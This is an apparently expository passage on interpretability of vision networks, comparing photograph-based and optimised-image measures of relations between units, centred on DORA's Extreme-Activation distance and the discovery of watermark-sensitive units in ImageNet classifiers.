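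*Into the Rabbit Hull* maps relations among 32,000 concepts within one model, DINOv2. An autoencoder extracted the concepts using 1.4 million ImageNet images. DINOv2 represents each image as 261 tokens, most of which stand for patches, and the autoencoder describes each token with about eight concepts. For every pair of concepts, the researchers multiplied the two activations at each token and summed the products over the tokens. The eigenvalues of the resulting table fell smoothly, whereas separate groups of concepts that fire together would have produced a few large values followed by a sharp drop. The table also differed clearly from one with the same values in shuffled positions, so the co-activations have some structure, but they don't form distinct clusters.

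A map of 32,000 concepts needs many images. Eight concepts are active on each token, so an average concept fires on one token in 4,000. Two unrelated concepts that fire this often would fire together about 20 times in 1.4 million images, but less than once in the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set. A pair that never fires together in the smaller set could therefore be either mutually exclusive or unrelated.

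The result also depends on whether one counts co-activation by token or by image. *Into the Rabbit Hull* describes "Elsewhere" concepts, which matter for recognising a class but fire everywhere except on the object. One such concept fires on the surroundings of a rabbit and stops firing if the rabbit is removed. The researchers confirmed this dependence by masking random parts of the images, and found that the rabbit's own region had the largest effect on the concept's activation. This concept and a concept for rabbit ears would never fire on the same token but would nearly always occur in the same image. A published co-activation figure therefore means little without the unit of counting.

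According to a footnote in the study, the correlation of 0.28 between co-activation and geometric similarity may even overstate the link. Multiplying each pair's co-activation by the dot product of its directions and summing over the whole table gives the total squared length of the reconstructed activations, which can't be negative. Some positive relation may therefore be built into any method that reconstructs activations as a sum of directions.

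### Two choices of images in one map

A map of sparse-autoencoder features depends on the images used to train the dictionary, which determine the concepts it contains, and on the images used to count how often those concepts occur together. The two sets may be the same. A dictionary trained only on birds would probably have no concept for lorries, so counting co-occurrences in street scenes could not reveal how the model relates lorries to roads. If the dictionary were trained on street scenes and the co-occurrences were counted in bird photographs, the lorry concept would exist but hardly ever fire.

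*IRIS* (2026), a study of how vision transformers respond to the orientation of lines, uses gratings, which are patterns of parallel stripes, as test images but trains its dictionaries of 2,048 features on a general image dataset. The paper's stated reason is that the dictionary should match the kind of images the model normally processes. A dictionary trained on gratings might have divided orientation very finely and represented nothing else.

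The choice of images affects how large a dictionary can usefully be. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) trained dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 concepts for the same two models, CLIP and DINOv2, on either COCO (everyday scenes) or CUB (bird photographs). Larger dictionaries kept improving the reconstruction on COCO but eventually stopped helping on CUB, apparently because they began to overfit.

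The relations that can be observed also depend on how the dictionary is trained. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) describes a dictionary of about 16,000 concepts for DINOv2 with separate concepts for a rabbit's ears, body, face and paws, which a more common type of autoencoder separated less clearly. Separate concepts make it possible to measure how often ears and paws fire together, a relation that doesn't exist in a dictionary with a single rabbit concept.

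Both Thasarathan and colleagues and *Into the Rabbit Hull* take the concepts and counts for their maps from ImageNet. It is therefore an open question how much the co-activations in either work would change with another image set, but experiments on simpler kinds of relation suggest that the change could be large.

### Keeping the network and changing the photographs

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, studied a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 types of scene. They explained it twice with the same methods, once using 19,733 images from ADE20k and once using 10,103 from Pascal. Both datasets have labels for objects and their parts. Each relation links a unit or a class output to one of these labelled concepts. As with the framework of Yan and colleagues, the same reasoning applies if the "concept" is the activity of a second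 unit.

NetDissect labels a unit with the concept that best matches the image regions where the unit is highly active. Of 123 units, 60 received very different labels from the two datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. For example, unit 239 was labelled a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal, and unit 257 changed from "tent" to "bus". Some of the other changes were slight, such as "plant" becoming "potted plant" or "computer" becoming "tv".

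A unit that responds to both horses and pool tables could produce such a result without contradiction. Ramaswamy and colleagues considered this and found that the concept from the other dataset usually scored below 0.04, the method's threshold for a label. However, ADE20k and Pascal differ in their labels as well as their pictures, and the method can only assign concepts that are labelled in the dataset it uses. Some of the 60 changes may therefore be due more to the different labels than to the different pictures.

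The relations between class outputs and concepts also changed. The researchers fitted a model that predicts the network's scene class from the concepts present in an image. For a hockey arena, the most important concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. For a cornfield, the Pascal list included dogs and the ADE20k list did not. Dogs appear in 12 per cent of the Pascal images and 0.5 per cent of the ADE20k images, so a chance association with dogs could far more easily affect the Pascal result.

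The largest apparent change was in concept activation vectors, which are directions in a layer's activations that separate images with a concept from images without it. For 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both ADE20k and Pascal, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the directions learned from each dataset and found an average cosine of only about 0.08. In a layer of 512 channels, the size of ResNet18's last convolutional layer, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so the two directions for "box" or "rock" were close to unrelated geometrically.

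The two directions for "ceiling" may still agree on photographs. The first example with two linear units had weights at right angles but a correlation of 0.9, and the same can happen here. Each direction separated its concept well on its own dataset, with an average area under the ROC curve of 92 for ADE20k and 88 for Pascal, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Many different directions can separate a concept well if the images vary along only some of the layer's dimensions. Testing whether the two "ceiling" directions disagree would require applying both to the same images and correlating the results. The cosine of 0.08 shows that the learned direction is unstable, but by itself it doesn't show that the two directions would pick out different photographs.

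A newer test found a similar pattern but is harder to interpret. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) compares three methods that propose a concept for a unit, using one network for general scenes and another for satellite images. All three did worse on the satellite network by the paper's main measures. Because both the network and the images changed, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the images.

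Correlations between channels can also change from one kind of photograph to another within a single dataset. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) computed a table of channel relations, called a Gram matrix, for each of 5,640 photographs of textures. Each entry is the product of two channels' activations, summed over all positions in the image. People had sorted the photographs into 47 classes such as "striped" and "woven". The researchers grouped the same photographs into 47 clusters by the similarity of their Gram matrices, and measured how much the clusters revealed about the classes.

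Perfect agreement would give log₂ 47, or about 5.5 bits. In the best layer of the best of 12 ImageNet classifiers, the clusters gave about 2.7 bits. Each network's weights were fixed, so any difference between its tables came from the photographs. If two channels had the same relation on every image, that relation could not help tell stripes from weaving. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the information lies in the relations. A Gram matrix doesn't subtract each channel's mean, so it also depends on how active the channels are, and that alone might separate many of the textures.

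Two images can have the same Gram matrices, and therefore the same relations between channels, but still be different pictures. Starting from random noise, one can adjust an image's pixels until its Gram matrices match those of a photograph. The result usually has the same texture as the photograph but a different spatial arrangement.

### Models that agree on photographs and differ on synthesised images

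A stricter test is to search for images on which two models disagree. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte did this in *Controversial Stimuli* (2020), with models that classify handwritten digits or small photographs of objects. Such models can agree on nearly all the test images, so those images can't be used to tell which model more closely resembles human vision.

To make a controversial stimulus, one chooses two models and a different class for each, for example "3" for model A and "7" for model B. The image starts as noise. Each step changes the pixels to raise the probability that A assigns to "3" and B assigns to "7", concentrating on whichever is lower. If A assigns "3" a probability of 0.9 and B assigns "7" a probability of 0.2, the next step concentrates on B. If the search succeeds, both models assign high probabilities to different classes, so at least one is wrong.

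People then judged hundreds of these images, along with ordinary ones. The models that best predicted their judgements also model how images are distributed. For the digits, the best was a generative model, and for the objects, it was a hybrid of a generative model and a classifier. No model fully accounted for the human responses. These differences between the models would have been hard to find on ordinary test images, where the models mostly give the same answers.

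Feather, Leclerc and colleagues used a different construction in *Model Metamers Reveal Divergent Invariances between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023). In the study of colour vision, metamers are lights that look the same but differ in physical composition. To make a model metamer, they recorded a layer's activations on a photograph, then adjusted the pixels of a noise image until the layer's activations matched. To the extent that the match is exact, every unit in that layer and every later unit that depends on it has the same value for both images, so the metamer produces the same co-activations in those units as the photograph.

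People often could not recognise metamers generated by matching late layers. Other models also tended to have trouble with them, and did better on the metamers that people recognised better. The model that generated a metamer was therefore insensitive to differences that affected other models, including models with similar training. Changes to the training made the metamers more recognisable, but the model that generated them still recognised them better.

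Feather and colleagues also found that a model's score on standard comparisons with the brain poorly predicted how recognisable its metamers were. In a related result for textures, De Paolis and colleagues found a correlation of −0.13 across 12 networks between the quality of the texture clusters and the average Brain-Score, a benchmark of how well a model predicts neural responses and behaviour in object recognition. Twelve networks are too few to conclude that there is no relation, since the data are compatible with a correlation anywhere from about −0.65 to 0.48.

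These experiments are evidence about pairs of units only by analogy, because they compare whole models that share no layers, mostly by their final answers. Two units in the same layer of one network receive the same inputs from earlier layers, which may limit how much their responses can differ. Searching for an image that raises one unit's activation and keeps the other's low would test a pair directly, but such an image would exist for almost any two units that are not exact copies, so finding one would show only that the units are not identical. It would be more informative to measure how far images have to depart from ordinary photographs before the activations of two correlated units diverge.

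### When ordinary images are enough

A user who needs to know what a network does on photographs may reasonably object that images made from noise are irrelevant. For example, if two channels correlate at 0.99 on the images the network will process, an engineer who wants a smaller network can probably replace one with a rescaled copy of the other and do little harm, however the two would respond to a controversial stimulus.

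This reply is convincing as long as the network's future images resemble those on which the engineer measured the correlation. It fails if someone can choose inputs to cause an error, or if the engineer wants to know what the channels compute. The results of Ramaswamy and colleagues also show that "photographs" is too broad a category, since ADE20k and Pascal are both collections of ordinary photographs. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using images whose distribution resembles that of the network's training data. This is easy for a classifier trained on ImageNet, but DINOv2 learned from a much larger collection of unlabelled images, so mapping its concepts with ImageNet already involves a change of dataset.

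## The two measures compared on the same networks

*DORA* (Bykov et al., 2022, last revised July 2023) compares the two methods fairly by applying both to the same units of the same network and putting the results on one scale. Its Extreme-Activation distance accepts either photographs or optimised images, and the rest of the calculation is almost the same for both.

### The Extreme-Activation distance

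The natural version uses standardised activations and divides the photographs into n blocks of d images. The photograph in each block that most activates unit 1 becomes one of the unit's n natural signals. The block size d sets how extreme these signals are, from ordinary photographs when d is 1 to the single most activating photograph when one block holds the whole collection. Bykov and colleagues prefer several signals because a single one can mislead, as the "dogsled" photograph does for the husky output.

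The synthetic version replaces the photographs with n images optimised for unit 1, each from a different random start. Bykov and colleagues make these images with the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. The number of optimisation steps, m, has the same role as the block size, since more steps give a more extreme image.

The next step is a cross-response in both directions. Feed unit 1's signals to both units and average each unit's activation over the n signals. This gives a vector of two numbers, unit 1's mean and unit 2's mean. Unit 2's signals give a second vector, with the units in the same order. If θ is the angle between the two vectors, the pair-wise Extreme-Activation distance is

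D = √((1 − cos θ)/2).

The scale matches that of the Pearson distance, with vectors at right angles giving about 0.71.

Suppose, for example, that unit 1's signals produce activations of 10 in unit 1 and 8 in unit 2, and that unit 2's signals produce activations of 7 in unit 1 and 9 in unit 2. The vectors (10, 8) and (7, 9) have a cosine of 0.97, so D is about 0.12. If each unit hardly responds to the other's signals, the vectors might be (10, 0.5) and (0.5, 10), which have a cosine of 0.10 and give a D of about 0.67.

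When the two units behave symmetrically, the distance depends on a single number. If each unit responds to the other's signals at a fraction c of its response to its own, then

D = (1 − c)/√(2(1 + c²)).

For linear units and optimised images of a fixed length, c is the cosine between the units' weights. For photographs, c equals the Pearson correlation r if the two standardised activations are jointly normal, because unit 2's average activation at any given activation of unit 1 is then r times that activation. In that case the natural distance adds no information beyond r. Selecting extreme photographs can add information only if the units are related differently at the top of their range than elsewhere.

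The layer-wise distance uses the same formula with longer vectors. Each vector records the mean activation of every unit in the layer on one unit's signals. Suppose the layer in the second invented example has a third unit, whose mean activation is 8 on both sets of signals. The vectors become (10, 0.5, 8) and (0.5, 10, 8), and the distance falls from 0.67 to about 0.52. Two units can therefore be fairly close in the layer-wise sense without responding to each other's signals, if their signals have similar effects on the rest of the layer.

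On real data, the pair-wise vectors behave much as expected. Bykov and colleagues took 100 natural signals for each of five ResNet18 outputs. The vectors for the husky and the malamute pointed in almost the same direction. The angle was wider for the Samoyed, wider still for the tiger cat, and a right angle for the aircraft carrier. They chose the five classes by hand to illustrate decreasing similarity, so the example shows how the measure works but gives little evidence of how often it works.

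### Raw activations and offsets

The synthetic version uses raw activations because, without photographs, there is no mean or standard deviation for standardising them. This makes it sensitive to offsets. For example, adding 5 to every entry of the second invented pair gives (15, 5.5) and (5.5, 15), which reduces the distance from 0.67 to about 0.42.

Such an offset can be meaningless. Adding 5 to all of a classifier's logits doesn't change any of its probabilities, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Two classifiers that give identical probabilities on every image can therefore have different synthetic distances between the same two outputs. The natural distance and the Pearson correlation stay the same, because standardising removes the offset.

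An offset changes the distance less when the activations are large. For the vectors (100, 5) and (5, 100), adding 5 to every entry lowers the distance only from 0.67 to 0.64. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) reports that activations on optimised images are almost always about ten times as large as on photographs.

The layer-wise distance is more sensitive to the offset, because the offset enters once for every unit in the layer. If 1,000 units each give 100 on their own optimised images and 0 on other units' images, all the distances are 0.71. Adding 5 to every activation reduces them to about 0.37.

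Bykov and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report that in their experiments the natural and synthetic angles were usually about the same. A common offset also tends to shrink all the distances together. This changes their order little, and a map of a layer depends mostly on that order. A researcher without photographs could remove the offset by subtracting each unit's average activation over all the layer's optimised images.

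In hidden layers whose units end in a rectifier, raw activations are never negative, so the synthetic distance cannot exceed 0.71. Like the simple cross-response, the distance then fails to distinguish opposed units from unrelated ones.

### Agreement on ResNet18's class outputs

To test directly whether the two measures agree, Bykov and colleagues compared them on all 499,500 pairs of ResNet18's 1,000 class outputs. They computed the natural pair-wise distance from 50 photographs per output and the synthetic one from 50 optimised images per output, then took the root-mean-square difference between the two distances over all pairs. They repeated this for different block sizes and numbers of optimisation steps.

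The error fell as the number of steps grew. At each number of steps, it was lowest with large blocks, so the synthetic distance agreed best with the distance from the most extreme photographs. For the husky and Samoyed outputs, Bykov and colleagues also plotted the activations on the optimised images, which lay along the directions of the natural vectors. These results are good evidence that the methods broadly agree, because the procedure doesn't guarantee agreement. The optimised images look very different from photographs, and one distance uses standardised activations while the other uses raw ones.

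The error is a weaker test of the pairs that matter most, because most pairs of ImageNet classes have little in common and both measures are probably near 0.71 for them. If 1 per cent of the pairs were related, and the measures differed by 0.3 on each of these but agreed exactly on the rest, the overall error would be only 0.03. An error calculated for the closest pairs alone would be more informative.

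### Alignment with human categories

Bykov and colleagues also compared the measures with human ideas of which classes are alike. They used four reference distances, three of them from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy from general to specific. One counts the links on the shortest path between two classes. Another takes a logarithm of the path length, scaled by the depth of the hierarchy. The Wu–Palmer distance uses the depth of the closest ancestor that two classes share:

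1 − 2 × (depth of shared ancestor)/(sum of the two classes' depths).

For example, two breeds at depth 10 with a shared ancestor at depth 9 would have a distance of 1 − 18/20 = 0.1. The fourth reference distance compares Word2Vec vectors, which a model learns from how words occur in text.

Bykov and colleagues compared the measures with the reference distances using the Mantel test, which correlates the matching entries of two distance tables, with significance assessed by shuffling the classes in one of them. They tested eight classifiers trained on ImageNet and eight trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. All the designs date from 2021 or earlier. The scores below are averages over the four reference distances and the eight networks, and every result for an individual network was significant at the 0.001 level.

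| Measure | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Minkowski distance (sum of absolute differences) | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Pearson distance | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Spearman distance | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Natural Extreme-Activation, pair-wise | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Natural Extreme-Activation, layer-wise | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Synthetic Extreme-Activation, pair-wise | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Synthetic Extreme-Activation, layer-wise | 0.40 | 0.40 |

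The layer-wise natural distance had the highest score on all 16 networks. The layer-wise synthetic distance scored below the Pearson distance on 14 of them. Bykov and colleagues describe the synthetic distance as on par with the measures that use data. That description is reasonable for the ImageNet averages if the comparison is with the older measures, but too generous for CIFAR-100.

The gap between the natural and synthetic scores also varied widely between networks, which the averages don't show. The layer-wise synthetic score was only 0.02 below the natural one on MobileNetV2, but 0.22 below it on InceptionV3 (0.27 against 0.49). The direct test of agreement used only ResNet18, so it may overstate how well the two measures agree on some other classifiers.

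Comparing whole profiles seems to have helped more than selecting extreme photographs. On ImageNet, the pair-wise natural distance did only slightly better than the Pearson distance (0.45 against 0.43), and the larger gain came with the layer-wise version. But the test did not include a layer-wise Pearson distance. One could build it by comparing the two units' correlations with every unit in the layer, and it might close much of the gap.

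The block size that best matched human categories differed from the one that best matched optimised images. In the tuning runs on ResNet18, blocks of about 50 photographs did best against the reference distances, while the comparison of all 16 networks used blocks of 200. ImageNet's validation set has one husky per 1,000 photographs, so a random block of 50 contains a husky about 5 per cent of the time and a block of 200 about 18 per cent. Most of the husky output's natural signals therefore showed something else, perhaps another dog or a snowy scene. Such signals probably reveal the output's broader category better than pictures of huskies do. Optimised images resemble the extreme signals from large blocks, which may be one reason they scored lower.

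These scores cannot show which measure reflects the network more accurately. If a network's outputs for brooms and safes both respond to watermarks, an accurate measure must place them close together, which lowers its score against WordNet. A measure can also score well for reasons that have little to do with what the units compute. Photographs of fish usually contain water, and photographs of furniture usually show rooms, so shared backgrounds could make outputs within a category correlate and raise the scores of the natural measures. Bykov and colleagues warn that networks can use different strategies from people, so matching human categories should not be the main goal of a distance measure.

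The scores show that each measure captures some real structure, since a table of random distances would score about zero. They are weaker evidence that the measures agree with each other. If one table of distances correlates with WordNet at 0.50 and another at 0.40, the correlation between the two tables could be anywhere from about −0.59 to 0.99.

### Stripes, watermarks and *Star Wars*

WordNet places the zebra, a mammal, far from the lionfish, a fish, but in ResNet18 the two outputs respond strongly to each other's natural signals. Bykov and colleagues took ten photographs for each output, each the one that activated it most in a block of 10,000, and noticed that the zebras and the lionfish both had black and white stripes. A classifier can sensibly use stripes to recognise either animal, yet the relation counts against the distance measure in any comparison with WordNet.

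A practical advantage of the Extreme-Activation distance is that it depends on only a few images, which a researcher can inspect. A Pearson correlation is computed over the whole collection, so its source is harder to trace. Bykov and colleagues say that natural signals are generally easier to understand than synthetic ones. But inspecting the images only suggests an explanation. To confirm that stripes raise the lionfish output, one would have to remove them from a zebra photograph and check whether the output falls.

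Researchers have run something close to such a test on ResNet18's outputs for broom and safe. The natural distance between these outputs is small, although the objects look nothing alike. Among the outputs' signals, Bykov and colleagues found four photographs that strongly activated both outputs and had only a watermark in common. It was unclear from the photographs alone whether the watermark was a coincidence.

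In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) watermarked copies of 998 ImageNet photographs with seven random characters at a random position. For 20 networks, they measured how well each class output separated the copies from the originals, using the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that a random watermarked copy activates the output more than a random original. "Broom" and "safe" were among the classes that responded most to Chinese characters. Since each copy differed from its original only in the added characters, the characters must have caused the difference in activation.

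The outputs that reacted most to Latin letters, Hindi characters or digits had a natural connection with text, such as "web site" and "book jacket". Those that reacted most to Chinese characters did not, which suggests that the networks had learned an accident of their training data. This supports the watermark explanation for the broom and the safe, but watermarks may not be the only reason for the small distance between them. Sellers photograph both objects, for example, and the pictures may share plain backgrounds.

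The evidence for this pair comes from natural signals, so it does not show that photographs hide spurious relations. Optimised images might have revealed the same relation. When Bykov and colleagues optimised images for several ResNet18 outputs that they suspected of responding to watermarks, including "broom", the images contained patterns like Chinese characters. Which method works better here depends on which images show the watermark. ImageNet contains many watermarked photographs, but a researcher who tested the network on a cleaned collection would have missed the relation, and optimised images would then have been useful.

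The paper's clearest example of missing data is CLIP's *Star Wars* unit, number 744, because ImageNet photographs give a misleading impression of what it responds to. Bykov and colleagues support the *Star Wars* reading with a method that finds text matching the unit and with the images that activate it most in a second collection, Yahoo's Creative Commons photographs. So natural images could reveal the concept if the researcher used the right ones. The optimised image was still useful because it pointed to the concept without anyone having to guess which collection would contain it.

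When suitable photographs are available, there is less reason to optimise images. The natural distance aligned better with human categories on every network tested, and it takes far less computation. With three optimised images for each of 1,000 outputs and 500 steps per image, the synthetic distance takes 1.5 million optimisation steps, each with a forward and a backward pass. The natural distance with 50 blocks of 200 images takes 10,000 forward passes. For class outputs, the main argument for the synthetic method is that the training data may be secret or too large to search, as with CLIP.

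### Several meanings, and responses below the maximum

Bykov and colleagues state two limits that apply to both forms of their distance. One is that the distance averages over the signals, which can hide that a unit responds to several different things.

Suppose the "broom" output has ten natural signals, six brooms and four watermarked photographs. The "safe" output gives 0 on the brooms and 9 on the watermarked photographs, so its mean is 3.6. If each output averages 10 on its own signals and 3.6 on the other's, the vectors are (10, 3.6) and (3.6, 10), and the distance is about 0.43. The distance would be the same if each output responded at 3.6 to all ten of the other's signals, although the outputs would then be moderately alike rather than sharing one distinct feature.

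Bykov and colleagues note that a mixture should produce high variance among the responses, and they found simple averages effective in practice. A researcher could check the variance, or plot the ten responses, with almost no extra work. These checks may fail with optimised images, because several random starts can lead to the same feature. If all of the broom output's optimised images showed brooms, the responses to them would vary little and the watermark would never appear.

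The other limit is that the distance is based only on what activates a unit most. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) used an artificial dataset to show that images with mid-range activations of an output unit can provide information about the layer below that the most activating images do not. They then selected mid-range images from real datasets to retrain classifiers and reduce their dependence on spurious correlations.

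This finding affects the choice between the two methods. The Pearson correlation already includes mid-range activations, and a researcher using photographs can study less extreme activations by selecting different images. Stopping an optimisation early does not give an equivalent set of images. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* tried this to match the activations of photographs, but the resulting images looked no more natural, had much lower colour contrast and hardly showed meaningful features.

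### Hidden layers, transformers and learned features

The direct test of agreement covered only class outputs, where the two measures are more likely to agree. Training pushes each output to respond to one labelled class, and the validation photographs contain examples of every class. Hidden units have no labels, and a collection of photographs may not contain what they respond to. Geirhos and colleagues found that most of a network processes images optimised for class outputs differently from photographs, so agreement at the output does not guarantee agreement in earlier layers.

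Bykov and colleagues applied the synthetic distance to hidden layers. In the last convolutional layer of CLIP's ResNet50, they made three optimised images for each of 2,048 channels and drew a map from the distances. Channels for neighbouring regions such as India, China and Japan lay close together. Another cluster contained 14 channels for reptiles, and a smaller one contained three for money and finance. They computed the distances without the training data, which is the situation the method was designed for. But they chose the clusters by eye and labelled them from each channel's optimised images and most activating photographs. They did not compare the map with one drawn from natural distances, so it is unclear whether photographs would have given the same neighbours.

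No later work seems to have repeated the matched comparison on hidden units, transformers or sparse-autoencoder features. Researchers still often relate hidden units by correlating them on photographs. *Complete or Sparse* (2026), for example, ran ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs through two convolutional networks and two vision transformers. For each unit in one network, it took the largest absolute Pearson correlation with any unit in another. Li and colleagues did much the same in 2015, but without taking absolute values.

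*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) compares units using another model's representations instead of the network's own responses. It collects the image patches that most activate each unit and places them in the semantic space of a model such as CLIP. Two units are close if CLIP represents their patches similarly. This makes it easy to search for a concept or compare different networks, but the distance depends on how CLIP represents the patches as well as on how the units behave. If a watermark had little effect on CLIP's representations, a broom unit and a safe unit might look unrelated even though each responds strongly to the other's images.

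Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, optimised images for output units and hidden channels of ViT-B/16, a transformer, and three convolutional networks. They described the images but did not measure relations between features. The transformer's images for class outputs were more abstract and diffuse than those of the convolutional networks, and lacked clear spatial boundaries. Yet a ViT had the highest layer-wise synthetic score, 0.53, of the eight ImageNet networks that Bykov and colleagues tested. The two studies may have used different versions of ViT, but together they suggest that an optimised image can be hard for people to interpret and still produce informative cross-responses.

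Two experiments with generated images give indirect evidence about the gap between outputs and hidden units. The images come from generators trained to produce realistic pictures and are not optimised to activate a unit. *CoSy* (2024) compared the activations of class outputs on photographs and generated images of the same 50 classes. The two distributions overlapped strongly, and the median was slightly higher for the generated images.

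*Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) reports a different result for hidden units. It paired 793 photographs with images from Stable Diffusion and examined a hidden layer of 64 units in a classifier based on InceptionV3. Even when the generator also followed the photograph's structure, the photograph activated more of the relevant units in 68.1 per cent of the pairs. The two studies used different networks and images, so the contrast may have other causes. Still, images that produce normal class scores may not produce normal activations in hidden units.

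*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that sparse-autoencoder features in early layers often fire on only a few patches of an image, sometimes on just one. A whole photograph shows little about such features, so the paper displays the most activating patches instead. A natural Extreme-Activation distance for these features would therefore work better with patches as signals than with whole images.

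Patches can also mislead, because the patch on which a feature fires may not be the one that makes it fire. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, point out that self-attention mixes information from the entire image. They traced the activations of CLIP features back to the input and often found that other patches were responsible. For example, a feature that seemed to detect an open mouth also needed eyes and a nose, making it a "roaring face" feature. Inserting the patches their method selected into images restored or suppressed a feature's activation more effectively than inserting the most active patches.

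This helps to explain a difference that Thasarathan and colleagues observed between photographs and optimised images. They used the method of Fel and colleagues to optimise one image per model for each of their shared concepts. One concept fired on brown grass in photographs, but some models' optimised images for it also contained birds. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that animals influence the concept's activation. This is consistent with the photographs, because a bird elsewhere in the picture could raise the activation on the grass without the concept firing on the bird itself. Alternatively, the optimisation may have added birds that have little effect on the concept's activation in ordinary photographs. Removing birds from photographs of grass and measuring the activation on the remaining patches could show which explanation is right.

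## Tests in which the right answer is known

When photographs and optimised images give different results for a pair of units in an ordinary classifier, we usually have no independent way to tell which is right. The broom and safe outputs showed that neither WordNet nor looking at the images can settle the question. A fair test needs units or classes whose features the researchers already know because they chose the training data or test images themselves.

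Researchers have built such tests by training a network on two very different kinds of picture, by adding watermarks to photographs, and by teaching a classifier false associations. Only the first kind of test scores distances between units directly. The others test whether a method can find an unwanted feature or the link from a feature to a class.

### Ten digits among 200 kinds of photograph

Bykov and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on 200 classes of small photographs from Tiny ImageNet and ten classes of white-on-black handwritten digits from MNIST. The digit outputs should differ sharply from the rest, and the researchers tested whether an algorithm could pick them out from the distances between outputs alone.

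For each measure, they computed the distances between all 210 outputs and gave these distances to each of five outlier detectors, algorithms that score how unusual each item is. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a random digit output gets a higher outlier score than a random photograph output. They averaged each result over 100 runs.

| Measure | Angle-based detector | Feature bagging | Isolation forest | Local outlier factor | One-class SVM | Mean |
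|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minkowski | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Pearson | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Spearman | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Natural Extreme-Activation, pair-wise | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Natural Extreme-Activation, layer-wise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Synthetic Extreme-Activation, pair-wise | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
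| Synthetic Extreme-Activation, layer-wise | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

On average, the pair-wise Extreme-Activation distance did about equally well with natural images (0.90) and optimised images (0.89), and better than the Pearson distance (0.80). The layer-wise synthetic distance (0.76) did slightly worse than Pearson.

The scores behind these averages varied widely. The Pearson distance scored 0.53 with one detector and 1.00 with another. The perfect score means that the correlations contained enough information to separate the digits, and that some detectors failed to extract it. They may have failed because the ten digit outputs were close to one another and far from the rest, in both the natural and the synthetic distances. A detector that looks for isolated points can miss such a tight group.

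The pair-wise version that used natural images did better than the version that used optimised images with three detectors, equally well with one and worse with one, so optimised images had no overall advantage. This is unsurprising if the natural distances were computed from images that included digits, because those images then covered what the digit outputs respond to. A harder test would compute the natural distances from photographs alone, with no digits among them.

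The 100 runs used one trained network and varied only the random settings of the detectors, so a gap of 0.01 between two measures means little. The task is also easy in one respect, because white digits on black differ from photographs in colour, background, contrast and shape. A watermark is harder to isolate because it appears inside ordinary photographs.

### Watermark detectors found without photographs

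ImageNet has no class for watermarks, so a unit that detects them has probably picked up an accident of the training data. Bykov and colleagues looked for such units in three ImageNet classifiers, in the last layer before the class outputs. They searched without photographs, making five optimised images for each unit, computing the layer-wise synthetic distances and applying the local outlier factor, which compares the density of units around each unit with the density around its neighbours. The same combination of distances and outlier factor had scored 0.87 on the digits.

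In ResNet18, this layer has 512 units, and the detector flagged the most unusual 1 per cent, which the paper counts as five units but lists as six. The optimised images for one of them, unit 154, contained patterns like Chinese characters. The researchers tested the unit with watermarked copies of photographs, as they had tested the broom and safe outputs. They used random characters so that a unit could not pass by recognising only particular words. Unit 154 had an AUC of 0.94, the highest in the layer.

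The units closest to unit 154 by synthetic distance were also sensitive to the characters. This is better evidence about relations than the discovery of unit 154 itself, because distances computed without photographs predicted which units would respond alike to a change in photographs. The evidence would be stronger if the paper had compared these neighbours with those found by correlating responses to photographs.

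The results for the other two networks were similar. In MobileNetV2, the detector flagged 13 of 1,280 units, and the optimised images for four of them showed character-like patterns. Their neighbours were also sensitive to Chinese characters, and the sensitive units formed a cluster on a map of the layer. In DenseNet121, the detector flagged 10 of 1,024 units, including one that detects Chinese characters. It flagged unit 427, which detects Latin text, only when the researchers raised the share of flagged units from 1 to 3.5 per cent. The unit's AUC on photographs with added Latin letters was 0.84, and three of its neighbours also scored highly.

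Bykov and colleagues then trained DenseNet121 further on chest X-rays, allowing all its weights to change. Unit 427 still had an AUC of 0.81, and both text detectors remained outliers. A hospital's X-rays probably contain no Chinese characters, so a search through them would be unlikely to reveal the Chinese detector. Optimised images have a clear advantage in a case like this.

The check proves that characters raise these units' activations, but not that the units respond only to characters. For example, unit 154 might react to any dense pattern of thin strokes. Testing copies with random scribbles of the same size would help to rule this out. The check also doesn't show how much the units affect the network's decisions.

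When the researchers fed the optimised images for ResNet18's watermark units back into the network, it mostly classified them as "carton", "swab", "apron", "monitor" or "broom". Earlier work had linked "carton" to Chinese watermarks. In the later test on 20 networks with watermarked photographs, Bykov and colleagues found the watermark effect for "apron" and "monitor" as well as for "broom" and "safe". At least four of the classes suggested by the optimised images were therefore confirmed with photographs.

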